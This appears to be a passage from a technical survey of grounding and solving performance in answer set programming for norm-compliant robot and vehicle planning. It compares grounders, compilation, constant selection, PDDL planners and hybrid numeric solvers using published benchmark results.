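Each piece has at most 10,000 copies. Some tools find such rewritings automatically. They cannot help if every variable occurs together with every other, as in a ban on three rooms that all open into each other:

```
:- open(A,B), open(A,C), open(B,C).
```

Grounding this rule can produce up to a million copies. In *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics*, Beiser, Woltran and Hecher (2025) handle constraints of this shape with body-decoupled grounding, which grounds each atom of the body separately. The size then depends on the number of arguments in an atom, here two, so the rule needs on the order of 10,000 copies. However, the solver has to work out which atoms belong together, which can take more time than the smaller grounding saves.

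Body-decoupled grounding also ignores how the rooms are connected. If 100 rooms lie in a row, no three of them form a triangle, so a standard grounder produces no copies of the rule, but body-decoupled grounding still produces about 10,000. Beiser and colleagues' program, newground3, therefore estimates the size of both groundings for each rule and picks the smaller. It leaves alone any rule that the grounder can evaluate completely, which includes many norms. For example, if the facts settle which wards have an emergency, the grounder works out every `forbidden(W)` without the solver.

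The table shows how many benchmark problems each grounder managed, always together with the same solver, within 30 minutes and 10 gigabytes of memory:

| Grounder | Hard to ground (of 1,000) | Hard to solve (of 8,509) |
|---|---|---|
| gringo, the grounder in clingo | 218 | 5,449 |
| idlv, the grounder in DLV | 281 | 5,469 |
| newground3 with gringo | 566 | 5,418 |
| newground3 with idlv | 710 | 5,434 |

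The gain on the first group is large, and the loss on the second is below half a per cent. However, the first group consists of random graphs with 20 to 100 per cent of all possible connections. Rooms in a building usually connect to only a few others, so the gain would be smaller on a robot's map.

### Lazy grounding, compilation and goal-directed evaluation

Lazy grounding has no separate grounding stage. *Compilation of Aggregates in ASP* (2021) describes a system that alternates between grounding and solving, and grounds a rule only once its body is satisfied. This saves memory but makes the search less effective, because the solver cannot use a rule to avoid a dead end until the system has grounded that rule. Of 1,640 hard-to-solve problems that the lazy system Alpha could read, Beiser and colleagues found that Alpha solved 183, while gringo with an ordinary solver solved 1,255.

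Compilation replaces troublesome rules with program code. *Partial Compilation of ASP Programs* (2019) introduced the technique for parts of a program. Each compiled constraint becomes a procedure that runs during the search and stops the solver from violating the constraint, so the solver doesn't have to store copies of it. In Beiser and colleagues' tests, the compiling system ProASP solved 389 of the 500 hard-to-ground problems it could read, more than any other system. But it could read only 320 of the 8,509 hard-to-solve problems. ProASP lacks choice rules, among other features. Many planning programs use choice rules, and programmers would have to rewrite them as pairs of rules with default negation.

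Goal-directed systems such as s(CASP) need no grounding. They suit questions about a single norm, such as whether the robot may enter ward a now, because most of the map is irrelevant to such a question. They still have to check hard constraints elsewhere in the program, since one of them could rule out the answer. When the task is to find the best of many plans, however, nearly everything is relevant. None of the benchmark comparisons discussed here includes a goal-directed system, so they don't show how one would perform against clingo.

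### A test on one industrial problem

The rankings change with the problem. Semmelrock and Friedrich (2026), in *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem*, tested these systems on a simplified task from Siemens. The program has to put things into cabinets and cabinets into rooms, with limits on capacity and ownership. One constraint keeps the numbering in order, so that no lower-numbered thing is in a higher-numbered cabinet than a higher-numbered thing:

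```
:- in(C1,T1), in(C2,T2), C1 < C2, T1 > T2.
```

With 400 things and 80 cabinets, this line alone has about 252 million copies. Doubling both numbers multiplies the copies by about 16.

Each system had one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory. The right-hand column gives the largest problem each system solved when it received the things in batches and kept its earlier decisions.

| System | All at once | In batches |
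|---|---|---|
| clingo | 400 things | 2,850 things |
| Alpha, with hand-written search advice | about 2,100 | not tested |
| ProASP | 350 | 5,900 |
| newground, an earlier version | 50 | 400 |
| clingo with constraint-aware guessing | not tested | 6,200 |

Body-decoupled grounding did very well in Beiser and colleagues' tests but came last in Semmelrock and Friedrich's because its solver ran out of time. Alpha did well because it had good heuristics for choosing what to try next. Real systems of this kind can have 30,000 modules. Extrapolating from their results, Semmelrock and Friedrich estimate that clingo's usual method would need more than 5 exabytes and 10,000 years for a system that large. This extrapolation is crude, but even if it is far off, faster hardware won't make the method practical at that size.

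Even when working in batches, clingo spent about 97 per cent of the time on grounding and less than 1 per cent on solving. Semmelrock and Friedrich argue that multi-shot solving would help little because every batch turns the earlier choices into facts and creates a new problem. They instead stop the grounder from writing out choices that are bound to fail. If a frame has room for one module and already holds one, a condition in the choice rule removes the option of adding another. This technique, called constraint-aware guessing, made the ground program 99.6 per cent smaller on the largest problem that could be solved both with and without it using equal batches.

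A planner could use the same idea to leave out moves into walls. Leaving out forbidden moves would be a mistake if the agent should be able to break the norm for a penalty, because removing the choice would also remove the violation from the program.

For working in batches, Semmelrock and Friedrich assumed that the program could always complete a partial solution without undoing anything. That holds for their cabinets, but if a robot commits to half a plan, every way of finishing it may break a norm.

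### Leaving objects out

A household robot fetching a cup does not need to reason about every object in the house. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Diminution*, select the relevant constants before grounding. For household tasks, a language model drafts a rough plan, and the program keeps the objects connected with it. For warehouse robots and for paths across a grid, it keeps the rows and columns along the edges of shelves and obstacles. The results with clingo were:

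| Task | Constants | Grounding time | Ground program | Growth per planning step | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | all | 144 s | 464 MB | 50.9 MB | 62% |
| | selected | 14 s | 40 MB | 2.0 MB | 5% |
| Warehouse | all | 57 s | 538 MB | 25.0 MB | 41% |
| | selected | 2.3 s | 5.8 MB | 0.3 MB | 5% |
| Grid | all | 183 s | 187 MB | 3.3 MB | 11% |
| | selected | 42 s | 108 MB | 2.1 MB | 0% |

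The real gains are probably larger, since a run that timed out counts only up to its last completed step. With all constants, each additional step in the household plan added about 51 megabytes even before the solver started to search.

Yang and colleagues generated the test problems so that at least one solution remained after the selection. In ordinary use, the selection may remove the only plan or allow one that the full program would reject. The researchers call a selection admissible if every answer set of the smaller program can be extended to an answer set of the full one. They prove that checking this is coNP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

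For norms, the second error is worse. Suppose the rough plan for making tea mentions the kettle and the cup but not the toddler on the kitchen floor. The program then contains no copy of the rule about carrying hot water near children, so the plan passes. A designer who uses this method should add everything a safety norm mentions to the selected constants, whether or not the task involves it.

### How hard the search is

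After grounding, the solver has to find an answer set. Deciding whether a ground program without disjunction has one is NP-complete. The solver can use the reduct to check a candidate set quickly, but there may be exponentially many candidates. A longer planning horizon also enlarges this search. An agent with four possible moves at each step has 4⁶ = 4,096 six-step plans and about a trillion twenty-step plans, while the ground program becomes only a little more than three times as large. Modern solvers learn from failed attempts and seldom have to try every plan, but this isn't guaranteed for every input.

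With disjunction, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Researchers generally assume that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Checking a candidate also becomes difficult, because the solver has to show that no smaller subset of it satisfies the reduct, and a candidate with n atoms has up to 2ⁿ subsets to exclude.

Not every disjunction has this effect. If the alternatives in a rule's head do not depend on each other in a circle, the programmer can replace the disjunction with default negation, and the problem stays in NP. This is true of the disjunctions between an obligation and its absence in Hatschka's common core. Adam and Eiter's saturation rules do contain such a circle, because the frog's moves help to establish that a plan is safe, and once it is safe, the program derives all of the frog's moves.

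Variables raise the complexity again, because they make a program much shorter than its ground version. With two constants, a single rule with 20 variables has over a million ground copies. Deciding whether a program has an answer set is NEXPTIME-complete in the length of the original program, even without disjunction. Most norm programs are easier than this bound suggests. If the rules stay the same and only the facts change, the number of copies grows as a fixed power of the number of constants. That power can still be four for a rule with four variables, as in the cabinet example.

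### Plans that must work in every case

Finding a conformant plan, which has to succeed whatever the environment does, is EXPSPACE-complete in general. Adam and Eiter point out that if the plan's length is polynomially bounded, the problem is only Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the usual settings.

The general problem is hard because the planner has to keep track of every state the agent might be in. Five true-or-false fluents give 32 states, but over four billion sets of states. A useful plan may also be extremely long. If the plan has to be short, the problem is to decide whether there is a plan that works for all behaviours of the environment. This combination of "there is" and "for all" is typical of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and ASP expresses it through a technique called saturation.

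The number of possible behaviours grows with both the horizon and the number of moving objects. One frog with four moves available at each step has 4,096 possible paths over six steps, and two frogs have nearly 17 million combinations of paths. This growth is one reason Gardener took so much longer with frogs than without, although the solver does not list the combinations one by one.

Adam and Eiter tested one remedy, shortening the horizon and the window, which weakens the guarantee. They suggest two others for later study. One is to use ASP(Q), which can pass the "for all" part to a specialised solver. The other is to chain two programs, with the first proposing plans and the second looking for behaviour that would defeat them. Each program would be simpler, but the second program might reject many plans before accepting one. Switching to telingo, the solver for temporal programs, did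 not help in their tests on predictable environments, and telingo also does not support multi-shot solving.

### Proving that a plan is the best

A solver that looks for answer sets with ever lower penalties can stop only once it has shown that no better one exists. This last search can take the longest because the solver has to rule out every remaining candidate, whereas each earlier search ends as soon as it finds a better plan.

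Suppose an agent has 20 unrelated pairs of duties. The two duties in each pair conflict, and violating either adds a penalty of 1. Every optimal answer set violates one duty from each pair, for a total penalty of 20, and there are over a million ways to do this. A solver can easily find one of them, but it may then go through many combinations before ruling out a penalty of 19.

Another strategy raises a lower bound on the penalty by looking for small groups of norms that cannot all be satisfied. Each of the 20 pairs is such a group, so the solver can quickly establish that the penalty is at least 20. In its basic form, however, this strategy produces no answer set until it reaches the optimum, so an agent that interrupts it has nothing to act on.

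If a solver is interrupted while searching for lower penalties, the best answer set it has found still satisfies all the hard constraints, though its penalty may be higher than necessary. With Tummala and Inclezan's traffic rules, a car could start with the plan from an early round of optimisation and still avoid every violation the hard constraints exclude. The plan might still include other violations that a longer search would have avoided.

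Using fewer and coarser penalties also helps, but it means treating different violations alike. Local search can improve a first solution by changing one part at a time. Semmelrock and Friedrich mention such a method for ASP but did not test it, because their problem was finding the first solution.

### ASP planners and PDDL planners

Designers who care mainly about speed may prefer a dedicated planner, most of which use the planning language PDDL. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Task Planning in Robotics*, compared clingo with the PDDL planner Fast Downward on three tasks. They wrote each task in both PDDL and clingo's input language, with the same actions, conditions and effects.

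| Task | What made it harder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visits rooms, some behind doors | more rooms to visit | clingo much faster below eight rooms, but its time rose more steeply |
| Robot hand stacks blocks | taller stack | Fast Downward's time hardly changed, clingo's rose |
| | 60 blocks instead of 15 | Fast Downward slowed down far more than clingo |
| Couples hike with cars and tents | more trips | Fast Downward gained the advantage |
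| | more cars or tents | clingo slowed down less |
| | more couples or places | no clear difference |

PDDL planners handled long plans better than clingo, which was better at handling many objects as long as the actions did not involve too many of them at once. In the hiking task, some actions take two couples and two places as arguments. When the number of couples rose from 5 to 10, clingo's average grounding time for a single trip increased from 16 to 354 seconds, while solving time stayed below 0.8 seconds.

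Clingo also did well when an action had indirect effects. For example, opening one door can make a series of rooms accessible, and the program has to follow the connections between them. Norms can require the same kind of reasoning, for instance if a robot must not leave open any route from the entrance to an isolation ward. To test this separately, Jiang and colleagues added the relation "above" to the blocks task, where one block is above another however many blocks are between them. Clingo's time changed little, while Fast Downward's rose considerably. Part of that rise may be due to a change in the planner's settings, because the configuration used for the ordinary blocks task could not handle such relations.

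The figures are old, since Fast Downward ran with configurations from a 2011 competition and clingo was version 4.5.4, whereas the studies from 2025 and 2026 used versions 5.7 and 5.8. The general pattern is still plausible because an ASP planner grounds a new copy of the rules for each step, so it slows down as plans get longer. A robot with a long route and complicated norms may do best with a PDDL planner for the route and an ASP program for the norms along the next stretch. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on service robots that switch between the two kinds of planner.

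### Speeds, distances and other numbers

Ordinary ASP has only whole numbers, and the grounder treats each as a separate constant. Consider a rule that a car must keep a gap of two seconds to the car in front, with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second:

```
:- gap(G,T), speed(S,T), G < 2*S.
```

With gaps from 0 to 200 metres and speeds from 0 to 50, the constraint has 2,550 copies per time step. If the programmer measures both in tenths, it has 250,500, so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times the space. Tummala and Inclezan encountered a milder form of this problem when they gave their car more speeds to choose from.

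Coarse numbers make the program faster but can hide a violation. A car at 20.4 metres per second needs a gap of 40.8 metres. If the program rounds the speed to 20, it accepts a gap of 40 metres. The programmer should therefore round speeds up and measured gaps down, so that any rounding error makes the car keep a larger gap than it needs.

Hybrid solvers keep the numbers out of the grounding. The ASP part decides which conditions apply, and a solver for arithmetic looks for values that satisfy them. In clingcon, an extension of clingo for whole numbers, the rule becomes:

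```
&sum{gap(T); -2*speed(T)} >= 0 :- step(T).
```

This condition has one copy per time step, however fine the units. EZSMT passes the arithmetic to a different kind of solver, which can also handle real numbers. Such systems work best with linear conditions like this one. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, which makes the arithmetic much harder. A designer may therefore have to approximate the curve with several straight lines, again erring toward caution.

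A numerical variable in a hybrid program always has some value, and if no sensor supplies one, the solver may choose any value that satisfies the constraints. A car with a broken distance sensor would then pass the distance test because the solver could choose a large enough gap. To prevent this, the program needs a separate condition that checks whether a reading exists, and a rule for what the car does without one.

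### Deciding within a fixed time

An agent that must act every tenth of a second cannot use a solver that usually takes a twentieth of a second but occasionally takes five seconds. Adam and Eiter's short average times for Pac-Man are encouraging, but a designer also needs to know the slowest times on the computer the agent will carry. They ran their experiments on a server with 24 processor cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. Jiang and colleagues leave tests on the small computers inside mobile robots to future work.

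The situation also changes while the solver runs. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 90 metres in the 6.5 seconds that the slowest Gardener setting needed for one step, so a plan based on its position at the start of the calculation would be useless. The program would have to start from a prediction of the agent's state when the answer arrives, and that prediction may be wrong.

Grounding is the worst stage at which to run out of time, because a partly grounded program yields no plan. It therefore makes sense to ground the program before the agent starts, with a window and a horizon small enough for the slowest case. During operation, the agent can check the next step first, keep the result, and then look further ahead while time allows. A longer plan replaces the previous one only if the solver finishes checking it against the hard constraints.

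If the solver runs out of time before finding an answer set, a plan that complies with every norm may still exist, so the agent should not treat the timeout as permission to violate a norm. It needs fallback actions that the designer has chosen beforehand. One is rarely enough, because the right action depends on the situation. Stopping is usually right for a delivery robot in a corridor, but not for a car on a railway crossing.
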